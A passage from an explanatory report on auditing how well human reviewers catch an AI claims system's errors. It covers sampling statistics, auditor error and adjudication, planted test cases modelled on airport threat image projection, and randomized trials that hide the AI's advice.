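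| Rate | Count | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final error rate | 8 of 400 | 2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| AI's error rate | 16 of 400 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.4% |
| Catch rate | 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 35% to 85% |
| False override rate | 2 of 384 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 10 of 12 | 83% | 52% to 98% |

If the insurer drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the final error rate, the upper limit of 3.9% is the rate at which a sample of 400 would contain eight errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would contain eight or more only 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, with *x* errors in *n* cases:

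Lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

Upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

The interval for the catch rate is very wide because only 16 of the 400 claims contain an AI error to catch. The insurer can't tell from this sample whether its reviewers catch a little over a third of the errors or most of them, but it can rule out the 12.5% catch rate of the inaccurate team described earlier.

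The last row can be used to judge whether human review helps at all, which is an easier question. As with the two teams described earlier, review helps only if this share is above half. The lower limit here is 52%, so the sample narrowly supports the conclusion that review helps.

The exact method is worth the trouble when errors are rare. The common alternative puts the same margin above and below the estimate, which can give impossible results. For example, the Department of Labor's letter includes a specimen report for an imaginary state with an improper denial rate of 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 points, a range that extends below zero. That rate corresponds to one error in the 131 cases completed, for which the exact interval is 0.02% to 4.2%.

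### Choosing the sample size

To plan an audit, the insurer can start from how precisely it needs to know the catch rate. A reasonable approximation is:

AI errors needed = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / margin²

Cases needed = AI errors needed / AI's error rate

For a catch rate of about 62.5% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.625 × 0.375 / 0.01, or about 90 AI errors. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, the insurer has to audit about 90 / 0.04 = 2,250 claims to find that many.

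| Margin on the catch rate | AI errors needed | Claims to audit | Auditors' time at half an hour per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 23 | 575 | 288 hours |
| ±15 points | 40 | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| ±10 points | 90 | 2,250 | 1,125 hours |
| ±5 points | 360 | 9,000 | 4,500 hours |

The more accurate the AI is, the more claims the audit needs. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, a margin of error of 10 points would require 9,000 claims. An insurer that can't audit a large sample at once can spread the audit over a year and combine the results, as long as the model and the reviewers' workload stay much the same. That would mean auditing about 190 claims a month at an AI error rate of 4%, or 750 a month at 1%.

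Many firms set the sample as a fixed percentage of decisions instead. Insurance Thought Leadership objects that a percentage means little apart from the decision being audited, and the arithmetic supports this. Ten percent of the insurer's 120,000 household claims would contain 480 AI errors, far more than the insurer needs. Ten percent of 2,000 travel claims would contain only eight if the AI made errors at the same rate. The precision depends on how many errors the sample contains and very little on the share of decisions it covers.

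No small sample size suits every audit. Appen's *How to*, a guide from a data-labeling company, advises customers that 30 to 50 rows are typically enough to gain insight into the quality of their data. That may be true when errors are common, but at the insurer, 50 claims would contain only about two AI errors.

A sample that is large enough for the whole firm may be too small for any part of it. If 400 sampled claims are divided among 20 reviewers, each has an average of 20 claims and less than one AI error, so the insurer can't use the sample to rank reviewers. Until 2002, Medicare's auditors reviewed about 6,000 claims for each estimate, which gave a national rate of improper payments but no rates for individual contractors or types of service. CMS now samples about 37,500 claims to calculate those rates too.

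### When the audit finds no errors

A sample without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 / *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

Upper limit when there are no errors ≈ 3 / number of cases

An insurer that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 claims can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. If it decides 120,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,200 wrong decisions. With a sample of 50 claims and no errors, it could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

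The number of cases here is the number in which an error was possible. If reviewers caught all 16 of the AI errors in a sample, the insurer could not report that they catch everything, since they might still miss up to about 17% of errors. (The rule of three gives 19%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

Very low error rates in published audits often rest on a handful of errors. Oklahoma reported an error rate of 0.15% for its Medicaid payments in 2025, against a national average of 6.12%, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation's lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). The auditors reviewed 288 claims that the state paid directly, plus 125 eligibility decisions, and found one of the 288 claims in error. One error in 288 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.01% to 1.9% of claims. That range isn't directly comparable with the official rate,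 which measures money rather than claims. Oklahoma's error rate is probably low, but one error is too few to estimate it to two decimal places.

### Sampling overrides more heavily

A simple random sample of 400 claims contains only about 12 overrides. The insurer can learn more about overrides by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and sampling each at a different rate. Suppose it audits 200 of the 3,600 overrides and 600 of the 116,400 accepted recommendations. Each sampled claim has a weight, which is the number of claims it represents. The weight is 3,600 / 200 = 18 for an override and 116,400 / 600 = 194 for an accepted recommendation.

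| Result | Sampled claims | Weight | Estimated claims in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer accepted (*A*) | 591 | 194 | 114,654 |
| AI right, reviewer overrode (*B*) | 33 | 18 | 594 |
| AI wrong, reviewer accepted (*C*) | 9 | 194 | 1,746 |
| AI wrong, reviewer overrode (*D*) | 167 | 18 | 3,006 |

The catch rate is 3,006 / (3,006 + 1,746), or 63%, and the final error rate is (594 + 1,746) / 120,000, or just under 2%.

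Leaving out the weights would seriously overstate the catch rate. The raw counts give 167 / (167 + 9), or 95%, because the insurer deliberately filled a quarter of its sample with overrides. An audit of overrides alone would be even worse because it would contain no missed errors, since a reviewer who misses an error has accepted the recommendation.

Stratifying makes some of the results much more precise. The share of overrides that were right is 83.5%, with an interval of about 78% to 88% instead of 52% to 98%. The estimate of the catch rate gains less precision because it depends heavily on the nine missed errors. The uncertainty in that number alone gives a range of about 48% to 79%, compared with about 44% to 79% from a simple random sample of 800 claims.

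To improve the catch rate further, the insurer has to find more of the missed errors among the accepted recommendations. It could sample more heavily where it expects them, for example among denials that a reviewer accepted in under a minute. Every accepted recommendation must still have some known chance of selection, because if the insurer skipped the slower reviews entirely, it would have to assume they contained no errors.

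The auditors should receive all the claims in one shuffled pile. If the 200 overrides arrived together, the auditors would soon notice that either the AI or the reviewer had been wrong in each one.

### The cost of sampling in batches

Auditing claims in batches, such as everything one reviewer handled in a morning, can be convenient, but claims in a batch tend to resemble each other. If the reviewer was tired or misunderstood an exclusion, several decisions may be wrong for the same reason, so the 20th claim adds less information than the first.

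The design effect measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (cases per batch − 1) × correlation within batches

The correlation is 0 if claims in the same batch are no more alike than any other two claims, and 1 if each batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose the insurer audits 20 batches of 20 claims and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 400 claims give as much information as 400 / 1.95, or about 205, independent claims. The interval for the final error rate is about 40% wider than it would be if all 400 claims were independent.

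Smaller batches reduce the loss. A hundred batches of four have a design effect of 1.15 and give about as much information as 348 independently sampled claims. When the files are on a computer, auditors rarely have a good reason to sample in batches.

An audit that takes eight claims from every week of the year can't leave out or over-represent an unusually bad week by chance, as an audit of all the claims from a few weeks could. The unemployment audits use weekly samples and weight each week by its number of payments.

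### When the auditor is wrong

So far every reference decision has been correct. Now suppose that auditors decide 3% of claims wrongly, and that their mistakes have nothing to do with the reviewers' mistakes. If 2% of the insurer's final decisions are wrong, the auditors will disagree with this share of them:

0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%

In a sample of 400 cases, the auditor would disagree with about 20 decisions. About eight of those decisions would be wrong, and the auditor would be mistaken about the other 12. An insurer that counted every disagreement as an error would report an error rate more than double the true one.

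Auditors' mistakes distort the catch rate even more. An auditor who wrongly decides a claim that the AI got right creates an apparent AI error. Reviewers accepted nearly all of the AI's correct recommendations, so nearly all of these apparent errors would count as errors the reviewer missed. The auditors would report about 27 AI errors in the sample instead of 16, and reviewers would seem to have caught about 10 of them. A true catch rate of 62.5% would appear as 36%. Auditing more claims would narrow the interval around this figure without correcting it.

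If the insurer knew the auditors' error rate, it could correct the final error rate:

True error rate = (disagreement rate − auditors' error rate) / (1 − 2 × auditors' error rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.0488 − 0.03) / 0.94, or 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the auditors' assumed error rate. If the insurer assumed that its auditors were wrong in 2% of cases, it would calculate a final error rate of 3%, and if it assumed 4%, it would calculate 1%. Reducing the auditors' mistakes is safer than correcting for them afterwards.

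### Double review and adjudication

One way to reduce the mistakes is double review, in which two auditors decide every case separately and a third person settles any disagreements. A cheaper alternative is adjudication, in which one auditor decides every case and more senior staff review only the disputed ones.

The insurer should flag for adjudication every claim on which the auditor disagrees with the AI or the reviewer. When the only options are to pay or deny, this includes all 12 overrides, because the auditor must disagree with either the AI or the reviewer. The insurer would also flag about 17 accepted recommendations, 11 of them because of the auditor's mistakes, for a total of about 29 claims.

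| | One auditor | Adjudication | Double review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to make for 400 claims | 400 | 429 | 823 |
| Time at half an hour each | 200 hours | 215 hours | 412 hours |
| Main weakness | About 12 wrong reference decisions | Nobody rechecks a claim if the auditor repeats the reviewer's mistake | Cost |
| Evidence of the auditors' reliability | None | From flagged claims only | From every claim |

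If the adjudicators decide all 29 flagged claims correctly, the measured catch rate rises from 36% to about 63%. The new figure is slightly too high, because the auditor will have repeated a few of the reviewers' mistakes. The improvement easily justifies the 15 extra hours of work.

One advantage of double review is that the insurer can see how often its auditors disagree with each other. If each auditor is wrong in 3% of cases, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 6%. The insurer can roughly estimate this rate by adding some unflagged claims to the claims that adjudicators review. This also hides which claims are in dispute, so adjudicators don't start each one by wondering who made the mistake.

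The rule for flagging cases for a second opinion must be fixed in advance and cover both findings of error and findings of no error. If the head of claims could ask for a second opinion only on findings of error, those opinions could only lower the error rate. Medicare's audit lets a contractor that disagrees with a finding ask for a re-review and then take the case to a CMS panel, but the contractor may file only two disputes a month. Contractors have no obvious reason to dispute a finding in their favor.

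Both methods are much less useful when auditors and reviewers share a misunderstanding. If everyone at the insurer learned in the same course that a stain always means a slow leak, the reviewer, the auditor and the adjudicator would all deny the kitchen floor claim, and the audit would record the denial as correct. The insurer can look for shared mistakes by sending some files to an outside claims expert or a plumber, and by comparing its reference decisions with those of courts and ombudsmen.

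The insurer could also collect new evidence. Unemployment investigators contact claimants and employers and verify wages, so they can discover facts that were not in the file. But a payment that was proper on the information available at the time may turn out to be improper later, as the U.S. Department of Labor notes alongside its figures on past audits. The insurer should therefore score reviewers on the original file and record separately whether later evidence changed the right answer.

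### Where experts reasonably differ

Reviewers can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants on legal document review, compared seven groups of reviewers who had assessed the same documents. Agreement was low, and pairwise comparisons did not show that any group was clearly the best. In such a case, using one group's answers as the reference would make the others look wrong without good reason.

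The usual measure of agreement between more than two people is Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement can be high. If two auditors each deny 10% of claims at random, they will agree on 82% of claims, mostly because both approve the claim. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5.

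Yang and colleagues illustrate the measure with synthetic data on 1,528 products, which three reviewers assessed using nine questions. Across the four questions they report, the overall kappa was 0.475, but kappa for individual questions ranged from 0.09 to 0.65. The low figure suggests that the question was badly written rather than that all three reviewers were careless. Because the data are synthetic, the figures don't measure the quality of Google's reviewers.

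An insurer can likewise have auditors answer several smaller questions about each claim, such as whether the damage was sudden and whether an exclusion applies. If the auditors agree about the invoice but disagree about how long a leak must last to count as slow, the policy manual needs a clearer definition.

When two auditors disagree, each should first write down the facts and the rule behind their decision. Often this resolves the disagreement by showing that one of them overlooked a document. If they read the policy differently, the person responsible for its wording should give a ruling, which the auditors then apply to every claim in the sample. The ruling should not count against reviewers who made their decisions before it was issued, if the old wording supported those decisions.

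For the remaining claims, either decision is defensible. The auditors should label them as open instead of taking a vote, and the insurer should report them separately. Suppose the sample has eight clear errors and 10 open claims. The final error rate is 2% if none of the open claims counts as an error and 4.5% if all of them do. The insurer should also check how reviewers decided the open claims. If they denied nine of the 10, they decided against the customer in almost every doubtful case, even though each denial was defensible.

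### Unemployment and Medicare audits in practice

Two large US programs have used random re-review for decades. They are useful examples of how to sample cases and make reference decisions. Neither measures a catch rate, because both score only the final decision, not the AI and the reviewer separately.

The unemployment program is called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, states audit about 24,000 payments a year in total, with at least 360 in each of the ten smallest states and 480 in each of the others. The investigators are independent of the staff who decided the claims. Each state also audits at least 450 denials a year, 150 for each of three types of reason. These audits can find people whom the state wrongly refused, which a sample of payments alone could not.

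Medicare audits a random sample of claims through its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing program. An outside contractor requests the medical records behind each sampled claim and decides whether Medicare should have paid it. The contractors that process the claims must state whether anyone reviewed each one by hand. An insurer needs that information too, along with the AI's recommendation, to calculate how often reviewers catch the AI's errors.

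| | Benefit Accuracy Measurement | Comprehensive Error Rate Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sample | About 24,000 payments, plus denials | About 37,500 claims |
| Who decides again | Independent state investigators | An outside medical review contractor |
| Evidence | Agency records, claimants, employers and others | The claim and the medical records |
| Latest rate of improper payments | 13.14% (fiscal year 2025) | 7.32% (fiscal year 2026) |

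The Medicare rate covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025 and corresponds to $33.96 billion in improper payments, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* notes that improper payments are not an estimate of fraud, since they include payments with missing signatures and other paperwork mistakes.

The rate was 6.55% a year earlier, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 7.2%, according to CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*. If the new figure is about as uncertain, chance could explain the rise. The interval is wide for 37,500 claims because CMS measures the share of dollars, so a few expensive claims can move the result a great deal. A simple count of wrong claims in a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about 0.25 percentage points. An insurer that reports both money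 and decisions should expect a wider interval for money and calculate the two separately.

The two programs also treat unresolved cases differently, which changes the headline figure. In the unemployment results for 2025, 13.14% of the money was improper, 85.14% was proper, and 1.72% was "unknown". FedScoop's *Acting Labor secretary eyes big budget boost for ID verification systems* reports a Government Accountability Office estimate of nearly 15%, or $5.6 billion, for the same year. The Department's figures give the same result if the unknown payments count as improper. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that CMS includes payments with too little information in its main rate.

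The clearest solution for the insurer is to report the lowest and highest possible error rates. If 12 of the 400 sampled files are too incomplete to decide and the other 388 contain eight errors, the error rate is between 2% (8 of 400) and 5% (20 of 400). The auditors should also separate missing paperwork from wrong decisions, since the two need different remedies. The distinction can involve a lot of money. In November 2026, CMS refused Minnesota $112.8 million in Medicaid funding after 78 of 330 sampled claims failed its review, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota*. The failures were documentation errors, which do not by themselves show that 78 people received care they should not have had.

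## Testing reviewers with planted errors and hidden AI advice

Because a random re-review finds so few AI errors, a firm can learn more about its reviewers from two experiments in its live work. It can plant cases with a known AI error in the reviewers' queue without marking them as tests. It can also hide or delay the AI's recommendation for a random share of real cases, to see how often reviewers reach the AI's answer by themselves and how often they only defer to it.

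### Planting a case with a known error

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the types of error, starting with those that random re-reviews and appeals have already found.
2. Build a realistic file for each error.
3. Set the rate, and let software pick the day and the reviewer at random.
4. Stop the case before it reaches a customer, a bank or another system.
5. Score the reviewer's decision against an answer fixed in advance.
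6. Debrief the reviewer.

The best test files come from the firm's own past errors. The audit team could copy the kitchen floor claim, change the names, address and dates, and keep the AI's wrong recommendation and its stated reason. An invented file is riskier because its writer knows where the error is and may make the clue too obvious. Two experts should decide each file separately before the test, and the team should drop any file they disagree on.

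Planting the error in a copy of a claim protects the customer. Replacing a correct recommendation on the live claim with a wrong one would be more realistic, but if the reviewer missed the error, a customer with a valid claim would be sent a denial letter unless the software stopped it.

Each fictional customer needs a phone number and an email address that the audit team controls, because a careful reviewer may call the customer or the plumber named in the claim. The claims software needs a hidden list of the planted decision numbers so that it holds back their letters and payments. It should also keep these cases out of fraud databases, the AI's training data and the figures the insurer reports to regulators. The staff who match the log with the mailing contractor's deliveries need the list too, or they will investigate 50 missing letters a month.

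The scoring rules should cover unusual answers. A reviewer who pays the claim because of the plumber's invoice has caught the error. One who pays because the customer sounds honest has reached the right result for a poor reason. One who passes the claim to a senior colleague has neither caught nor missed the error. The team should count these outcomes separately.

In the debriefing, the reviewer sees the file again, with the document and the policy rule that show the error. The team should then retire the file, since reviewers talk to each other.

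### What 50 planted cases can show

Suppose the invented insurer plants 50 cases a month among its 10,000 real claims, and reviewers catch 20 of them. The catch rate is 40%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%.

To find 50 AI errors by random re-review, auditors would have to decide roughly 1,250 claims, which would take 625 hours. If each planted case takes two hours to build and check, 50 cases would take at most 115 hours, including up to 15 hours of reviewers' time at a maximum of 18 minutes per case.

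The results measure the team's catch rate much more precisely than any one reviewer's. Fifty planted cases a month is 2.5 per reviewer, and a reviewer who normally catches 40% of errors will miss both of two errors 36% of the time. After a year, a reviewer who has caught 12 of 30 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 59%. Judging individuals therefore takes a year or more, and even then only large differences will show.

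Planted errors can't reveal false overrides, where a reviewer rejects a correct recommendation, so the team should also plant some files with correct recommendations. A reviewer who recognizes a test then can't assume that the right answer is to override. But these files measure the rate of false overrides poorly, so the insurer still needs random re-review. With a catch rate of 40%, its reviewers do more harm than good if they override more than about 1.7% of correct recommendations. If they override none of 50 planted correct ones, the team can conclude only that the rate is probably below 6%.

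### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used planted cases for more than 20 years. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a security officer reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the officer checks the bag's image again without it. EU rules require extra training for officers who detect too few of the fictional items.

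In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the X-ray machine.

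Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore help tell better screeners from worse ones. But they overstate how many real items screeners find, because screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of smuggled ones. Buser and colleagues cite mixed earlier evidence from a 2017 study, which found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

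It is less certain whether the projections improve detection. The average score rose over the four years, but screeners may have gained experience, received better training or learned to recognize the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The study had no comparison group of screeners working without projections.

The airport data also show how many tests it takes to compare individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, required between 93 and 189 tests per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.9 required between 357 and 728. The number went up as scores approached 100%, because screeners then differed less. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test that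 is *k* times as long:

New reliability = *k* × old reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

If claims reviewers' scores behaved like the screeners' in the best half-year, 30 planted cases a year would give *k* = 30 / 93 and a reliability of about 0.43. More than half of the variation between reviewers would then be due to chance. At 30 cases a year, reaching 0.7 would take three to six years. Hofer and Schwaninger had already recommended combining data over longer periods and using a large, representative library of threats in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005).

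### Whether planted cases are too easy or too obvious

Reviewers might catch planted errors because the errors are easier to spot than real ones, or because the files look like tests. Both happen in airport baggage screening. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threat images and considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

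The odd-looking images affected the detection rate less than the easy ones did. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but without them the share of missed threats at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out simple bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

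An insurer's planted files should be as long and untidy as the claims on which its AI really makes mistakes, not simple claims with one receipt and one photograph. To find out whether the planted files look like tests, the audit team can show an experienced claims handler 20 files, tossing a coin each time to choose between a planted file and a real one, and ask the handler to identify each. A handler who was guessing would get about 10 right, and 15 or more only 2% of the time.

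The insurer can check whether planted errors are harder to catch than real ones by comparing them with the errors that random re-review finds. In the sample of 400 claims described earlier, reviewers caught 10 of 16 real errors (62.5%), compared with 40% of planted errors, so the planted errors seem harder. The gap could be due to chance or to the choice of errors. The last column of this invented breakdown combines results from several random re-reviews.

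| Type of AI error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of real AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread date or amount | 10 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| Overlooked document | 15 | 7 | 47% | 30% |
| Misapplied exclusion | 25 | 5 | 20% | 20% |

Half of the planted cases involved exclusions, which account for only a fifth of real errors. Weighting each catch rate by its share of real errors gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 47% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 58%, which is close to the result of the random re-review. This estimate is imprecise because much of it depends on 10 planted cases.

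The insurer should also compare planted and real errors of the same type. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted date errors but only half of the real ones, the planted errors would be too easy to catch. This comparison is slow, because a random sample of 400 claims would contain only about eight real errors of even the most common type. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned a faster comparison for airport screening. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a laboratory test of the same screeners on real and fictional threats. An insurer could give its reviewers a mixture of planted files and old claims with confirmed AI errors, using only claims the reviewers have not seen before.

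### Alertness and deception

Tests may also make reviewers more careful than usual. Airports test screeners partly for this reason, since people tend to miss rare targets and screeners would otherwise almost never see a bomb. At the insurer, the AI already makes about 400 errors a month. Planting 50 more raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to only about 4.5%, so the planted errors themselves should have little effect on alertness.

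Knowing that tests exist could have a larger effect. To measure it, the insurer could start by testing 10 of its 20 reviewers, chosen at random, and compare how many real errors each group catches. It would need to audit about 2,000 claims from each group for a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. If the tested group did better, customers would benefit, but the catch rate would describe only reviewers who expect tests. Planting errors at a low rate throughout the year is better than planting them every March, because staff might be more careful only in that month.

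The ethical objection is that planted cases deceive staff. A reviewer may worry about a customer who doesn't exist, or lose trust in managers who set traps. The main reply is that a firm only has to hide which cases are planted. The screeners in the airport study knew that the system monitored their performance, and the airport discussed each covert test afterwards with the screeners involved. An insurer can tell reviewers that it plants cases, how often, why and who sees the results. It can also consult their representatives before it starts. Employment or data protection law may require these steps.

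Even when the testing is open, disciplining someone for a single miss would be close to punishing bad luck, since there are only 2.5 cases a month. Managers should see only team results until there are enough cases to judge an individual. The team should also avoid distressing files, such as a fire in which a child died, when a burst pipe would test the same skill.

Immediate and delayed debriefing both have drawbacks. Airport screeners learn within seconds whether a bag contained a fictional threat, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see that it didn't may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Reviewers could make the same mistake if their screen showed that a case was not a test. A monthly conversation avoids this, but the reviewer may have forgotten the case by then.

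### Hiding the AI's recommendation

Planted cases show that reviewers miss errors, but not whether the AI's advice is the cause. A firm can find out by hiding the advice from reviewers on a random share of claims. The AI still processes every claim, and the log records its recommendation, but on those claims the reviewer's screen must hide the recommendation and anything that reveals it, such as the stated reason.

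All the numbers in this example are invented. For one month, the software hides the AI's recommendation on 1,000 of the 10,000 claims. Auditors make reference decisions for those 1,000 and for a random 1,000 of the rest. In each group, the AI is right on 960 claims and wrong on 40.

| Who decides | Correct where the AI is right (960) | Correct where the AI is wrong (40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
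| AI alone | 960 | 0 | 96% |
| Reviewers alone, advice hidden | 900 | 32 | 93.2% |
| Reviewers with advice | 955 | 25 | 98% |

Reviewers and the AI do better together than either does alone. But the AI's advice made reviewers less accurate on the 40 difficult claims. They decided 32 correctly without it and only 25 with it. Of the 15 they got wrong with the advice, they would probably have got about eight wrong anyway, and the AI's wrong recommendation misled them on the other seven.

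The trial also separates agreement from deference. Reviewers gave the AI's answer on 970 claims (955 correctly and 15 wrongly) when they could see its advice, and on 908 (900 correctly and 8 wrongly) when they couldn't. Most acceptances were therefore real agreement, and deference accounts for about 62 claims in 1,000. Deferring was usually sensible, since the AI was right on 55 of the 62.

The first finding is more certain than the second. The advice raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 6.6, so it clearly helped overall. On the claims that the AI got wrong, it lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 37 to a rise of 2. The insurer would need about 2,500 claims in each group to settle the second question by hiding advice alone. It would need far fewer cases if it combined the two experiments, showing the wrong recommendation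 on half of its planted cases and hiding it on the other half. About 100 cases in each group would then give it an 80% chance of detecting a 17.5-point difference. If it planted 50 cases a month, the test would take four months.

Hiding useful advice harms some customers. In the example, 68 of the 1,000 customers in the hidden group would get a wrong decision, compared with 20 in the group whose reviewers see the advice. The insurer can prevent most of this harm by recording the reviewer's decision and, if it differs from the hidden recommendation, sending the claim to a second reviewer before any letter goes out. This would take 92 extra reviews, which would include 60 of the 68 wrong decisions.

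Another option is to delay the advice. The reviewer records a decision, sees the AI's recommendation and may then change the decision. The insurer can see every change, and every customer still benefits from the AI. But reviewers may defend a decision they have already recorded, or may read the file more carefully because they must first decide without the AI, so their final accuracy is not a reliable measure of accuracy under the usual procedure. The reviews also take longer.

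### A trial with a judge in Wisconsin

Researchers ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have been arrested must deposit money, called cash bail, to go free. A scoring formula recommends for or against cash bail based on age and criminal history. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases.

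The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% with it. The advice therefore had some influence but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. A firm that saw agreement rise after introducing an AI could not conclude that its decisions had improved.

Courts face the same selective labels problem as the bank described earlier. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it. Because the advice was hidden in randomly chosen cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how much it changed the judge's error rate. They could calculate only a range for the formula alone, but that range still showed that the formula would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. An insurer can directly measure the accuracy of its reviewers with AI advice, its reviewers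 without it, and the AI alone, because its auditors can decide a denied claim again.

### How repeated exposure changes reviewers

Earlier cases affect how a reviewer handles the current one. Someone who sees the AI's advice half the time may learn to trust it less than someone who always sees it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such effects.

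They calculated how far off a trial can be if it hides advice case by case. In their simplest model of growing automation bias, reviewers agree with the AI more as they see more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial:

Error in the estimated benefit = −(share of cases with hidden advice) × (2 × AI's accuracy − 1) × rise in agreement from constant exposure

Suppose constant exposure raises agreement by 4 percentage points at the insurer, where the AI is 96% accurate. A test that hides the advice on half of the claims would understate the advice's benefit by 0.5 × 0.92 × 4, or about 1.8 points. Hiding it on 10% of claims, as in the example, would reduce the understatement to about 0.4 points. Real habits are more complicated than this model, but the model supports hiding advice on a small share of cases.

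Wang and Baiocchi propose varying access to the AI's advice by reviewer instead of by case. Some reviewers always see the advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it on different dates. Comparing new users with long-term users shows the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just lost the advice with those who never had it shows whether the first group has lost skill.

Twenty reviewers are probably too few for this design. In the researchers' simulations of automation bias, this design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to be more accurate overall than hiding advice case by case, even when habit had a strong effect. All the insurer's reviewers have also used the AI since March 2026, so it has no group that never saw the advice. If the reviewers have lost some skill, the 93.2% in the example understates how well they decided before they had the AI.

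### Checklists or tests

Regulators could instead check human review against a list of requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that reviewers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors and overrode them correctly.

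A checklist is cheap, and a small firm can complete one without hiring a psychologist. But a firm can pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. The list can also grow without limit, because an auditor could always ask for a more specific skill or a shorter shift. Tests provide direct evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, but they require expertise, and a good result for one system may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after each software update or change of staff.

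Planted cases address some of these objections. They take the insurer about 115 hours a month, and they continue all year, so they also cover updates and new staff. They do not solve the problem of context, so the travel claims team would need its own planted cases.

Fairness is hard to test with either approach because, as Langer and colleagues point out, it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. An insurer can plant a misread invoice with an undisputed answer, but before planting an "unfair" recommendation it would have to choose a definition, such as equal treatment of two otherwise identical claims from different neighborhoods. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and firms could justify theirs after the fact.

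As a compromise, they suggest using a checklist first and adding a test if the results are unclear. This could miss the firms that most need testing, because their checklists may look clear. The risk tier in the registry is a better trigger. Every high-tier system would get planted cases or a hidden-advice trial, however good its paperwork. The checklist is still useful for things an auditor can verify by looking, such as whether the screen has an override button.

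## Acting on what the audit finds

An audit helps customers only if the firm decides beforehand which results it will act on. Once managers have seen a disappointing figure, they can easily find reasons to call it acceptable.

Financial auditors routinely set such limits in advance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for auditing companies, auditors set a "tolerable rate" of failures when they plan a sample to test a control, such as a required approval. This is the highest failure rate at which they could still rely on the control. The standard gives examples of 5% or less when the auditor has no other tests to rely on, and 10% or more when they have some. An insurer shouldn't copy these percentages, because they measure missed steps in a procedure, many of which harm nobody.

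### Setting limits from harm to customers
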